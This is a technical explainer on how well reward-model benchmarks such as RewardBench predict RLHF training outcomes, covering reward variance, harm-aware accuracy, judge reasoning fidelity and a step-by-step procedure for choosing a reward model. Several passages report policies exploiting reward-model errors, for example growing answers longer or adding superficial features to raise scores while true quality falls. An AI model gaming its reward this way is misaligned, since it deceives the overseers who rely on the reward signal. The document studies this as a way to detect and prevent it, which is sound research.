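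Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy further, so the reward model has to tell good responses from slightly better ones. If so, a benchmark for PPO should contain responses like those the policy will write later in training, even if another model writes them. RewardBench's easiest Chat pairs instead test whether a reward model can tell a strong model's response from a much weaker model's.

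### More responses per prompt

Comparing more responses to each prompt also helped, but only slightly. With two responses per prompt, accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.64 with both best-of-n and PPO results. With five, the correlations rose to 0.66 and 0.67. Replacing accuracy with other measures of agreement between the two rankings raised the correlations to at most 0.68 and 0.69.

Using five responses per prompt also makes the test set larger, so Wen and colleagues repeated the comparison with the total number of responses fixed. More responses per prompt were still generally better than more prompts, but the advantage shrank as the test set grew.

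The extra labelling reduces the benefit further, because sorting five responses takes more comparisons than choosing between two, and human comparisons contain errors. When the team simulated noisy labellers and fixed the number of comparisons, extra responses still helped to predict best-of-n results but gave no significant advantage for PPO. The case for longer lists in a PPO benchmark is therefore strongest when labels are easy to obtain, such as when a program can check the answers.

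### Matching the prompts

A benchmark can also differ from training in its prompts. Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite a growing share of the test prompts, either rephrasing them or replacing them with new prompts of the same type. Rephrasing had little effect on how well accuracy predicted best-of-n results. For PPO, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and results fell steadily as the share of rewritten prompts grew.

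Using benchmark prompts of the right type didn't guarantee good predictions either. Accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics items had a correlation of 0.61 with mathematics results under best-of-n, but only 0.15 under PPO. With PPO, accuracy on the safety items predicted results on the Chat prompts better than accuracy on the Chat items did, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.35. The team suggests that different types of prompt influence one another during PPO because every update changes the whole policy. A developer who trains on several types of prompt therefore can't assume that the matching benchmark section best predicts results on each type.

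Shang and colleagues compared accuracy on RewardBench 2 with accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set. ArmoRM labelled the responses in both tests, so a difference in labellers can't explain the results. These Spearman correlations with the gain from training are calculated from their published tables:

| Policy | Accuracy on training prompts | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
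| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | −0.12 | −0.40 |
| OLMo 2 1B SFT | −0.21 | −0.89 |
| Qwen3 1.7B Base | 0.34 | 0.18 |

Accuracy on the training prompts was a better predictor than RewardBench 2 accuracy for all four policies, although the responses came from an existing dataset and not from the policy. Matching the prompts can therefore help even without on-policy responses. But the prompts may not explain the whole difference, because RewardBench 2 uses four responses per item and the other test uses pairs. The matched test was still a poor predictor, with two of its four correlations below zero.

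### Do the studies contradict each other?

Malik and colleagues changed the reward models' base and training data while keeping the benchmark the same, and their results seem to show that a match with the policy is essential. Wen and colleagues' results seem to show that it hardly matters, but they kept the reward models the same and changed who wrote the test responses.

All ten of Wen and colleagues' reward models were built on Llama 3 8B Instruct, the same model as the policy. They were all matched in the Tulu experiment's sense, so differences in lineage couldn't affect their ranking. Their correlation of about 0.6 with PPO results may therefore be too optimistic for a public leaderboard, where the models have many different bases.

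Benchmark scores didn't predict PPO results at all for the nine matched Tulu models, once the swapped-label models were set aside. These nine all learned from intact labels, and their PPO results barely differed, so there was almost nothing for a benchmark to predict. Wen and colleagues' flipped labels, by contrast, produced reward models of clearly different quality, which explains the apparent conflict between the two findings.

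Neither team tested reward models on responses from a policy partway through training, where the apology problem would show up. Kim and colleagues provide the closest evidence, because their measure of overoptimization, described earlier, follows a policy as it moves away from its starting point. They recommend taking a benchmark's responses from a variety of models, which is consistent with Wen and colleagues' finding that the responses don't need to come from the policy's own model.

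### Newer experiments with on-policy responses

Recent studies have mostly used on-policy responses to train reward models rather than to benchmark them. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) trained three versions of a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used each to train a Qwen3 8B policy. GPT-4.1 labelled the preference pairs and also judged the trained policies.

| Source of the reward model's training responses | Win rate of the policy | HealthBench score |
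|---|---|---|
| The policy's own base model | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

Training the reward model on the policy's own responses worked better than training it on a much stronger model's responses. Using both raised the win rate but not the score on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. The paper suggests that Gemini's responses mainly taught the reward model superficial features that GPT-4.1 likes. The base model was the same in every case, so the source of the responses can matter even when lineage doesn't change. But these results are about training data, and they don't show that a benchmark made from the same responses would be better at ranking reward models.

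*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that judges that reasoned before answering did better on a fixed test, but judges that gave only an answer generally produced better policies, except with the smallest policy. In a smaller experiment, a judge saved after 250 training steps, with 79.2% accuracy, also gave better results when used to train a policy than a later, more accurate version.

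The paper considers the policy's changing responses a possible cause but doesn't claim to have shown it, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The model that graded the policies may also have overrated them. In one run with an answer-only judge, 94% of the policy's responses began with the same line, yet the policy received a high grade.

Another approach is to change the reward model as the policy changes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* gives the reward model information about the policy's internal state, which differs between normal responses and ones that exploit the reward. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model during training, using the policy's latest responses. With methods like these, a benchmark score from before training describes only the initial reward model.

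## What does accuracy leave out that matters in training?

Accuracy records only whether the chosen response scored highest. As described earlier, Wen and colleagues' overoptimization results showed that two reward models with similar accuracy can affect a policy very differently. Later studies have traced such differences to the spread of the scores, which responses a reward model misjudges and, for generative judges, the reasons behind a verdict.

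### The spread of the scores

During training, the algorithm compares each response's score with the average score of the policy's responses to the same prompt. Responses above the average become more likely, and responses below it become less likely. In the simplest case, the policy has one adjustable number for each response, and each update changes that number in proportion to

$$\pi(y \mid x)\,\bigl(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\bigr),$$

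where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy writes response $y$, and $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's average score on the prompt. If all the likely responses score about the same, every push is close to zero, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly.

Suppose a policy answers a prompt with response A, B or C a third of the time each, and with D about once in a million attempts. A is the best response and D the worst. Two invented reward models score them:

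| Response | Reward model P | Reward model Q |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.98 |
| C | −0.6 | 0.96 |
| D | −1.0 | −1.00 |

Both models order all six pairs correctly, so both have an accuracy of 100%. But the push towards A is ⅓ × 0.8 = 0.27 with model P and ⅓ × 0.02 = 0.007 with model Q, so the policy starts learning 40 times more slowly with Q. The reward variance captures this difference:

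$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\bigl(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\bigr)^2\right]$$

The variance of the reward is 0.43 for reward model P and 0.0003 for reward model Q. These figures depend on the policy as well as the reward model. For a weaker policy that writes A half the time and D the other half, both reward models have a variance of 1 and would work equally well.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that low variance slows training for any policy that writes text one token at a time, as language models do. The time needed to raise the average true reward by a given amount is at least

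$$t \geq c\,\bar V^{-1/3},$$

where $\bar V$ is the average variance over the training prompts at the start, and $c$ depends on such things as the size of the gain and the KL penalty. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time grows tenfold. For a simplified policy, the paper also proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while one that gets almost every pair wrong is fast. The inaccurate model only has to score one good response far above everything else.

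### Testing variance against accuracy

The paper's main experiment used Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, as the policy and ArmoRM as the gold reward model. The team trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth by multiplying the gold reward model's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This keeps the order of the responses to each prompt but removes nearly all of the spread in scores on those prompts. The table shows some of these models after the team put their scores on a common scale.

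| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward model, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The policy trained with the compressed model improved much more slowly than policies trained with less accurate models. Early in training, an imperfect reward model raised the gold score faster than the gold reward model did. But the gains from imperfect models levelled off sooner and could reverse as the policy exploited the models' errors. Policies trained with accurate models also usually reached a given gold score with less drift from the starting policy. Variance therefore matters most in short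 training runs, and accuracy becomes more important as training continues.

The team repeated the experiment with a smaller policy, with different starting data and with another gold reward model. The table gives each measure's Pearson correlation with the gain in gold score after one epoch, across the six reward models. The last column uses the plain average of variance and accuracy.

| Experiment | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Variance and accuracy averaged |
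|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, first trained on UltraFeedback | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, another gold reward model | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

Variance was a strong predictor only in the first experiment. In the third, five of the six reward models had similar variances, so variance could do little to distinguish them. The comparison also puts accuracy at a disadvantage, because the team built the compressed model to combine perfect accuracy with low variance.

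High variance isn't enough either. The team trained six policies with each of four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and the score it assigned rose the most every time, but it never produced the largest gain in gold score. It was also the least accurate of the four on every policy's responses. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which has the highest RewardBench score of the four, gave the best result for four of the six policies, although one of those wins was within the variation between runs.

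Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by a constant greater than 1 raises its variance, but this isn't a reliable fix. Training estimates each update from a few sampled responses, and when the real score differences are small, noise can dominate the estimate. Scaling up the scores amplifies the noise along with the differences. In the team's preliminary tests, rescaling didn't change the overall pattern.

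A reward model can also spread its scores too much. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) finds that reward models are often oversensitive, meaning they give different scores to equally good responses. Those differences add to the variance, but the policy learns nothing useful from them, as with the invented model G's preference for "red" over "green" in the rainbow example. In the paper, grouping similar scores together improved the margin between right and wrong answers on RewardBench 2's Ties items for three of four reward models.

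The margin test described earlier makes up 40% of the Ties domain's score. Malik and colleagues also acknowledge that variance affects RLHF. But Ties is small, and its fixed answers can't show how widely a reward model would spread the scores of a particular policy's responses.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Reward models that are equally good at choosing among a policy's responses can still produce very different results when used to train it. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compared several ways of training a reward model, using a one-billion-parameter Llama policy. Three of the resulting models did about equally well in best-of-n sampling, but the policy soon got worse when trained against two of them with PPO, because it exploited their errors.

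Shang and colleagues classify reward model errors by their effect on training. An error is any difference between the reward model's score and the true reward. Its effect depends on how much training raises or lowers each response's probability, which is determined by the response's current probability and how its score compares with the average.

Some reward model errors hardly change training. If a bad response gets the wrong score but still scores below the policy's average reward, training makes it less likely anyway. An error on a response that the policy almost never generates also has little effect, because the expected update weights each response by its probability. Such an error can still matter for best-of-n sampling with a large n, or later in training if the policy begins to generate such responses.

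The best-known harmful error is scoring a bad response above the best one, which can lead the policy to exploit the error. Scoring a common bad response above average is a smaller error, but it can also hinder the policy's improvement, even if the best response scores higher.

The surprising category is beneficial errors, which make the true reward rise faster than accurate scores would. Shang and colleagues demonstrate them with five possible responses. The best has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and three bad ones have −1. In one version, the policy starts by writing the best response 5% of the time, the mediocre one 50% of the time and each bad one 15% of the time. Its average reward is

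$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.45 \times (-1) = 0.$$

The next table shows the initial push on each response with the true rewards and with an error that lowers the mediocre response's score from 0.8 to −1.

| Response | Starting probability | Push with true rewards | Push with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | +0.05 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Each bad response | 15% | −0.15 | −0.015 |

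With the true rewards, the push towards the mediocre response is eight times as strong as the push towards the best one. Because the probabilities must add up to 100%, the best response at first becomes less likely. Once the policy writes the mediocre response almost every time, its average reward is close to 0.8 and the pushes nearly vanish, so it can stay there for a very long time. With the error, the best response becomes more likely from the start.

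Seven pairs of these responses differ in true quality. The true rewards order all seven correctly, an accuracy of 100%. The faulty reward model orders only four correctly, an accuracy of 57%, because it gives the mediocre response the same score as the three bad ones. Accuracy is therefore higher for the true rewards, even though learning is faster with the faulty model's scores.

The delay can grow without limit as the best response's starting probability shrinks. But the proof assumes a single prompt, exact updates and responses that share no features. If the best response resembles the mediocre one, learning the mediocre one may also make the policy more likely to produce the best one. Two good explanations of the same idea share many words, so the delay may often be shorter in real language models.

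Shang and colleagues found a similar trap with real language models. They added two constraints to each prompt, such as starting the response with a verb, and trained Qwen3-1.7B with two kinds of reward. One gave half a point for each constraint the response met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier at first, half points could lead the policy to learn only the easy one. The all-or-nothing reward could teach both, but in about half of the runs the policy learned neither. A low score for mediocre responses therefore helps only if the policy sometimes produces better ones.

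### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues used this classification to design a new metric, harm-aware accuracy. It forgives a ranking error if every rejected response scores below the policy's average:

$$\text{harm-aware accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_j r(x_i,y_{ij}^{r}) < \max\bigl\{r(x_i,y_i^{c}),\ \bar r(x_i)\bigr\}\right]$$

This formula uses the same notation as the one for ordinary accuracy and adds $\bar r(x_i)$, the policy's average score on the prompt, which the team estimated from ten sampled responses.

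In one item from the example above, the mediocre response is chosen and a bad one is rejected. The faulty reward model scores both −1, and the policy's average score is −0.9. Ordinary accuracy counts the item as a loss because the two scores are tied, but harm-aware accuracy counts it as a win because −1 is below the policy's average. The faulty model wins all seven pairs this way, so it ties with the true rewards at 100%. Harm-aware accuracy no longer penalizes the helpful error, but it still doesn't show that the faulty model would train the policy faster.

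Shang and colleagues tested the metric on the four policies and 13 reward models from their experiment described earlier. They also tried a version that gives more weight to items whose responses the policy is likely to write. The Spearman correlations below, calculated from the published tables, are between each metric and the gain in gold score. All the metrics use prompts from the policy's training set.

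| Policy | Accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| OLMo 2 1B SFT | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B Base | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Harm-aware accuracy was clearly better than ordinary accuracy for the two Llama policies and about the same for the other two. For Qwen, the two measures differed by at most 0.4 percentage points, probably because the untrained policy's average score was so low that few rejected responses fell below it. Weighting helped with OLMo but not consistently elsewhere. Shang and colleagues report that the correlations stayed below 0.4. With 13 reward models, even a correlation just under 0.4 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.8.

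The metrics can also be compared by how much the policy gains from the reward model each metric ranks highest. For both Llama policies, the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy produced the largest gain of all 13. The one with the highest ordinary accuracy produced a gain 26% below the largest for the bigger Llama policy and 18% below it for the smaller one. For OLMo, the top reward model by harm-aware accuracy fell 22% short of the largest gain, compared with 16% for the top one by ordinary accuracy. For Qwen, both metrics ranked the same reward model highest, and its gain was 3% below the largest.

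Both metrics can underrate a reward model that works well in training. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest ordinary accuracy of the 13 reward models, and it was also at or near the bottom on harm-aware accuracy for the bigger Llama policy and OLMo. Yet it produced the second-largest gain for both of those policies. Its high variance in the earlier experiments may explain this, since neither metric measures the size of the gaps between scores.

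Harm-aware accuracy also depends on suitable prompts. When Shang and colleagues calculated it on RewardBench 2 items, it predicted the gains poorly, as ordinary accuracy did.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Generative judges produce written reasoning, which can also be checked. In *R-Align*, Lai and colleagues compared two judges with almost the same accuracy, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. They used each to train a copy of Qwen3-8B with PPO. The judge compared each of the policy's responses with a reference response from another model, and the reward was 1 if the policy's response won and −1 otherwise.

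| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2, in pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Correct verdicts with unsound reasons | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Correct verdicts with sound reasons, as a share of all items | 70.2% | 56.0% |
| Effect on the policy | Improved | Got much worse |

Rewards rose in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the judge, the policy's average over eight tests went from 53.9 to 59.1, while training with RRM-32B made its results collapse.

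The second row of the table is the rate of spurious correctness, the share of correct verdicts whose written reasons miss what made the chosen response better. In the paper's example, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. A judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but says that it does so because the reply has bullet points. A policy trained by this judge could learn to add bullet points to cold replies. The third row is the fidelity score, which counts an item only if both the verdict and the reasons are right:

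$$\text{fidelity} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{spurious correctness})$$

The judges are 0.6 points apart on accuracy but 14 points apart on fidelity, in the opposite direction.

Across the judges that Lai and colleagues used for training, the policies' results had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with fidelity on RewardBench 2 and 0.38 with accuracy. Much of the gap comes from RRM-32B. For the other six judges, whose results the paper lists in full, the correlations are 0.81 for fidelity and 0.66 for accuracy. All six are versions of Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, so the evidence that fidelity is the better predictor is weaker than the overall correlations suggest.

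Changing how a judge is trained gives more direct evidence. Rewarding Qwen3-14B only for correct verdicts raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3, a dataset with written human comments, from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised its rate of spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%. When Lai and colleagues rewarded the judge only if its verdict was correct and its reasons were sound, the rate fell to 29.2%. The policy trained with this second judge averaged 61.7 on the eight tests, compared with 59.4 for the policy trained with the first.

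### Who checks the reasons?

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons for *R-Align* and decided whether each judge's reasons matched them. For RewardBench 2, it received the correct label and had to justify it, so its explanation may differ from the benchmark builders' reasons for preferring that response. Gemini 3 Pro also had the lowest rate of spurious correctness as a judge, 1.7%, which is unsurprising because it was grading its own reasons against references it had written. People checked 53 of its decisions, all on HelpSteer3, and mostly agreed with them.

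*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' reasons with human ones. GPT-5 split the human comments in HelpSteer3 into separate points, and the paper measured what share of those points appeared among a judge's five main reasons. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's share was almost 50% lower. In one item, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters. Both judges picked the right response, but one of o3-mini's reasons was the heading "Under 100 Characters", while one of o3's was that the other response's advertisements were too long.

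Even the best judges matched only about 40% of the points that people raised. Their other reasoning could still be right, because a response can have more faults than a person lists.

Wang and colleagues also trained two judges in the same way except for the reward, then used each to train a policy. The policy whose judge had learned to match human reasons as well as verdicts scored 69.1% on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts, and the other scored 62.0%. On the hard prompts, they scored 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error.

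A judge's written reason may still not be what caused its verdict, because the judge can pick a winner first and then find something to praise. After training on verdicts alone, the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. When the team rewarded only the reasons, the judge learned to give verdicts that contradicted them. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* also found mismatches between judges' verdicts and their reasoning. A judge could therefore learn to write better explanations while still choosing responses on the same superficial grounds.

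### Is any replacement ready?

None of these measures is yet a proven replacement for accuracy. Fidelity has the strongest reported correlations, but it works only for judges that write reasons, so it can't score scalar reward models such as Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. Reward variance and harm-aware accuracy work for scalar models, but both require responses from the policy, so they would produce a different ranking for each policy instead of one public leaderboard.

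The evidence also comes mainly from the teams that proposed the measures, and none of their experiments compared a measure with training results for more than 13 reward models. Most of the graders were other models, which may miss the same flaws as the reward models. A stronger test would fix the formula in advance, apply it to new reward models and policies, and have people grade the results. Until someone runs such a test, a low variance or a high rate of unsound reasons is better used as a warning about a particular reward model than as a way to rank reward models.

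## How can someone choose a reward model for a particular training run?

No public score can show which reward model will best train a given policy, so choosing carefully means combining public scores with tests on the policy itself. The steps below go from cheapest to most expensive, so that most candidates are ruled out before training. The GPU costs are rough estimates based on Malik and colleagues' figures for 8-billion-parameter models.

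| Step | Reason | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Discard weak candidates by public score | Benchmarks identify bad reward models fairly reliably | Under an hour |
| 2. Read the domain scores that match the task | An average can hide a weakness that matters | Under an hour |
| 3. Check base model, training prompts and data | A mismatch can spoil training | A few hours of reading |
| 4. Score fresh responses from the policy | Public items may not reveal a bias that this policy would exploit | 5 GPU-minutes per candidate, plus sampling |
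| 5. Run best-of-n on a labelled set | It tests judgement on the actual task | 11 GPU-minutes per candidate, plus up to 60 hours of labelling |
| 6. Run short training trials | Some failures appear only as the policy changes | 150 GPU-hours per trial |

The last figure assumes a trial one-fifth as long as a full PPO run of 768 GPU-hours.

An invented example shows how the steps work together. A team has fine-tuned Qwen3 8B to answer customers' questions about household appliances, and wants to improve it with RLHF. It considers five reward models, also invented:

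| Candidate | Benchmark average | Factuality | Same base as the policy? | Public training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 86 | 84 | No | No |
| Birch | 83 | 85 | Yes | Yes |
| Cedar | 82 | 83 | No | Yes |
| Elm | 81 | 68 | Yes | Yes |
| Pine | 62 | 60 | Yes | Yes |

### Narrowing the list with public information

The team drops Pine, which is 24 points behind the leader. It keeps the other four, since gaps of a few points are weak evidence of how training will turn out. The cutoff should be generous because, in the Tulu experiments, matched reward models almost 19 points apart trained the policy about equally well.

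Factuality matters most here because false statements about appliances could be dangerous, so the team checks those scores next. It drops Elm, which trails Cedar by 15 points on Factuality even though its average is only one point lower.

The third step is to check how the developers made each remaining candidate. The Tulu policy did poorly when trained with a reward model from another lineage. Other experiments didn't show the same pattern, so a different base is a reason for caution rather than rejection. A reward model that splits text into tokens differently from the policy can also complicate the training code.

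While building Nemotron-Cascade at Nvidia, Wang and colleagues found that RLHF often became unstable or collapsed when its prompts were unlike those in the reward model's training data. They therefore took their RLHF prompts from the reward model's preference data, leaving out mathematics because including it had lowered the policy's AIME 2025 score by 2%. A team can copy this approach only if the reward model's developer has released the data. Ash's developer hasn't, so the team can't check for contamination or choose familiar prompts. The team keeps Ash for now but notes the risk.

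### Scoring the policy's own responses

The team now samples 16 responses to each of 300 typical prompts, using the same sampling settings as in training, and scores them with Ash, Birch and Cedar. Reading each candidate's highest-scored responses quickly reveals obvious mistakes. The scores also show whether a candidate distinguishes between the policy's responses, and they provide the policy average needed to compute Shang and colleagues' harm-aware accuracy.

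The same responses can help to predict what the policy will learn. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested a forecast for replacing one reward model with another. For a feature $f$, such as length or the number of headings, they calculate

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\operatorname{Cov}_x\bigl(f(y),\; r_{\text{new}}(x,y) - r_{\text{old}}(x,y)\bigr)\right],$$

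where $\operatorname{Cov}_x$ is the covariance across responses to prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages over prompts. A positive value means that the new reward model favours the feature more than the old one does. Both models' scores must first be on the scale that training will use.

Suppose four responses to one prompt have 200, 300, 400 and 500 tokens, and Ash's scores minus Birch's are −0.2, 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The average length is 350 tokens and the average difference is 0.05. Multiplying each response's two deviations from these averages, then averaging the products, gives a covariance of 20. Dividing that by the standard deviation of the lengths, 112 tokens, gives 0.18. If the other prompts give similar results, a policy trained with Ash should write longer answers than one trained with Birch.

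In the paper's main experiment, the forecast got the direction of change right in all 20 cases where it was consistent across starting policies. The covariance explained 84% of the changes in length, compared with only 7% for forecasts based on the more obvious test of deleting a feature, such as the headings, and seeing how far the score falls. The policy had just 1.7 billion parameters, so the method needs testing on larger policies.

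The forecast doesn't show whether longer answers would be worse. To predict how quality will change early in training, the team can replace length in the formula with a stronger judge's score.

### How large should the labelled set be?

For best-of-n, each candidate picks one of 16 responses per prompt, and the team checks whether the pick is correct. Two candidates can be compared only on prompts where one picks a correct response and the other an incorrect one. If $d$ is the share of such prompts and $\delta$ is the difference in accuracy that the team wants to detect, the number of prompts needed is about

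$$n = \frac{7.85\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}.$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. To detect a 5-point difference, the team needs about 310 prompts if $d$ is 10%, 620 if it is 20% and 930 if it is 30%. For a 10-point difference, 150 prompts are enough when $d$ is 20%. A pilot with 100 prompts gives a rough estimate of $d$.

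The prompts should be a random sample of those the assistant will face, kept out of training. Where an answer key or a test program exists, it can label every response. Otherwise, two people should check each response that a reward model picks against written criteria, without knowing which model picked it, and a third should settle disagreements. The other responses don't need labels. With three candidate reward models and 620 prompts, the first two people would each read at most 1,860 responses, which takes 62 hours at two minutes per response. Candidates often pick the same response, which reduces the work.

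When requests have no correct answer, people can directly compare the responses that two candidate reward models pick. If $d$, the share of prompts with a clear winner, is 60%, detecting a 5-point difference between the shares of prompts each model wins takes almost 1,900 prompts. A small team may have to settle for detecting a 10-point difference, which takes about 460.

In the example, $d$ is about 20% and the team labels 620 prompts. Ash's picks are correct 74% of the time, Birch's 73% and Cedar's 66%. The team drops Cedar but can't tell whether Ash or Birch is better. If it only wanted a reward model for best-of-n sampling, it could stop here and use either.

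### What to watch in a training trial

A fair trial changes only the reward model. *EnGRICH* (2026), which introduces a way of training generative judges on human critiques, is a useful example. It compares four reward models by training a policy with each for 100 steps, using the same starting policy, prompts and settings.

Identical training settings can still favour one candidate, because a reward model with widely spread scores can have a stronger effect on the policy. Rescaling each candidate's scores to a similar spread on the starting policy's responses reduces this problem. Candidates may also need different input formats. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) tested each rival reward model in PPO with and without a reference answer, and reported the better result.

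The team runs each trial twice with different random seeds. The four trials cost about 600 GPU-hours, most of the price of a full run, which is why only two candidates get this far. The invented averages are:

| Measure | Starting policy | After training with Ash | After training with Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the reward model's own score | | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Average response length, in tokens | 310 | 540 | 345 |
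| KL divergence from the starting policy | 0 | 24 | 11 |
| Independent judge prefers the trained policy | | 49% | 58% |

Ash's own score rose more, but the judge found no improvement, and the answers became 74% longer. The team also checks an earlier Ash checkpoint, with a KL divergence of 11, in case the policy was better before it moved so far from the starting policy. The judge prefers that checkpoint to the starting policy only 52% of the time. The team drops Ash, which ranked first on the leaderboard, and trains with Birch.

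Longer answers aren't always worse, so the judge's score should account for length and formatting. When Nvidia compared training recipes for its seven-billion-parameter reward model, limiting extreme rewards raised the policy's Arena-Hard score by two points but lowered its style-adjusted score by almost one point. Both changes are small, though someone who checked only the unadjusted score would have seen an improvement.

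The judge must also be independent of the candidate reward models. The forecasting study used two Skywork-Reward-V2 models as its stronger judges, which would be a poor choice for a team considering a Skywork reward model. Measuring the training reward on new prompts isn't an independent check either, because the policy may exploit the same errors in the reward model there.

A large KL divergence is a reason to examine a policy more closely, but it doesn't prove that quality has fallen. Wang and colleagues made eight altered versions of a reward model, but left two out of the main analysis because the policies trained with them wrote far too long answers. For the other six, they measured how far the original model's score had risen above the stronger judges' scores. Late in training, this gap tended to be larger for policies with a larger KL divergence. But in a later test planned in advance,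 quality didn't fall as KL divergence increased.

The same experiments show that stopping a trial too early can mislead. The ranking of the six versions at around step 25 was largely reversed by step 200, with a Spearman correlation of −0.77. Short trials aren't always misleading, since three ordinary replacement reward models kept their order. But even a 100-step trial can miss a later collapse. With the seven-billion-parameter reward model, Wang and colleagues at first got only about 350 stable steps. They then changed how they averaged the loss and limited extreme rewards, which extended training to 950 steps. The team should therefore keep monitoring the same measures during the full run, and also test skills it doesn't want the policy to lose.

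### Taking the recipe instead of the model

Malik and colleagues recommend using the preference data and training method of the top model on RewardBench 2 to train a new reward model that suits the developer's own setup, rather than simply downloading the top model. Suiting the setup usually means starting from the same model as the policy, which avoids the lineage problem.

This can take much less compute than RLHF. Training one of their eight-billion-parameter reward models took 64 GPU-hours per pass through the data, and two passes took a sixth as many GPU-hours as one PPO run. But each 70-billion-parameter model took 1,280 GPU-hours, more than a PPO run. In the example, the team could use Cedar's recipe to train a reward model from its own base model and enter the result as a new candidate. It can't do this with Ash because Ash's data is private.

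A retrained model needs the same tests as any other candidate, because a training recipe doesn't work equally well on every base model. Adding Skywork's preference data to the Tulu data raised the RewardBench 2 average by 9.6 points for reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but by only 3.4 points for those built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Formatting can matter even more. A reward model that Nvidia's team built on Qwen3-14B scored 46.4 on RewardBench in the base model's reasoning mode and 91.7 with that mode switched off.

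Some recipes require too much data and compute for most teams to copy. Skywork-Reward-V2 used 26 million pairs, about 74 times as many as Malik and colleagues' largest mixture. At Malik and colleagues' training speed, one pass over those pairs would take nearly 5,000 GPU-hours for an eight-billion-parameter model. A team without the compute or data can still use the finished model for best-of-n sampling, where lineage seems to matter less. If the team needs RLHF, it should rely more on training trials and, when the results are close, prefer a candidate that shares the policy's base.

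### How laboratories have chosen

Reports from 2025 and 2026 describe simpler procedures than this one. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a family of open multilingual language models, used Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B without retraining it and cited the reward model's high benchmark rankings.

Nvidia's team trained its own reward models for Nemotron-Cascade and chose among them mainly by RewardBench score. It also compared reward models of four sizes in training, so its report includes both benchmark scores and training results. The team wrote that the field had no agreed standard for predicting which reward model would produce the best policy.

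At Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B because an open reward model would let others reproduce their work. In their training trials, they compared sets of prompts, not reward models. With prompts from HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction-following got worse. They chose 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, an older dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and added a penalty for long responses.

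The policy's Arena-Hard score on difficult prompts rose from 83.1 to 89.1, and its scores on the other tests monitored during the run changed by at most 1.3 points. This shows that the reward model worked with those prompts and that penalty, but not whether another reward model would have worked better. Chang and colleagues note that post-training reports often leave out details needed to repeat the work, so these three may not be typical.

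### What benchmark authors could publish

The most useful addition to a leaderboard would be a file with every model's score for every response. For RewardBench 2, that is only about 7,000 numbers per scalar reward model, excluding the Ties subset. Users could then weight the domains for their own task, calculate the uncertainty in the gap between two models' scores, and see where the models disagree.

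Besides the disclosure labels and costs discussed earlier, each leaderboard entry could list the reward model's base model and the sources of its training prompts. A link to the training recipe would help people who want to retrain the model.

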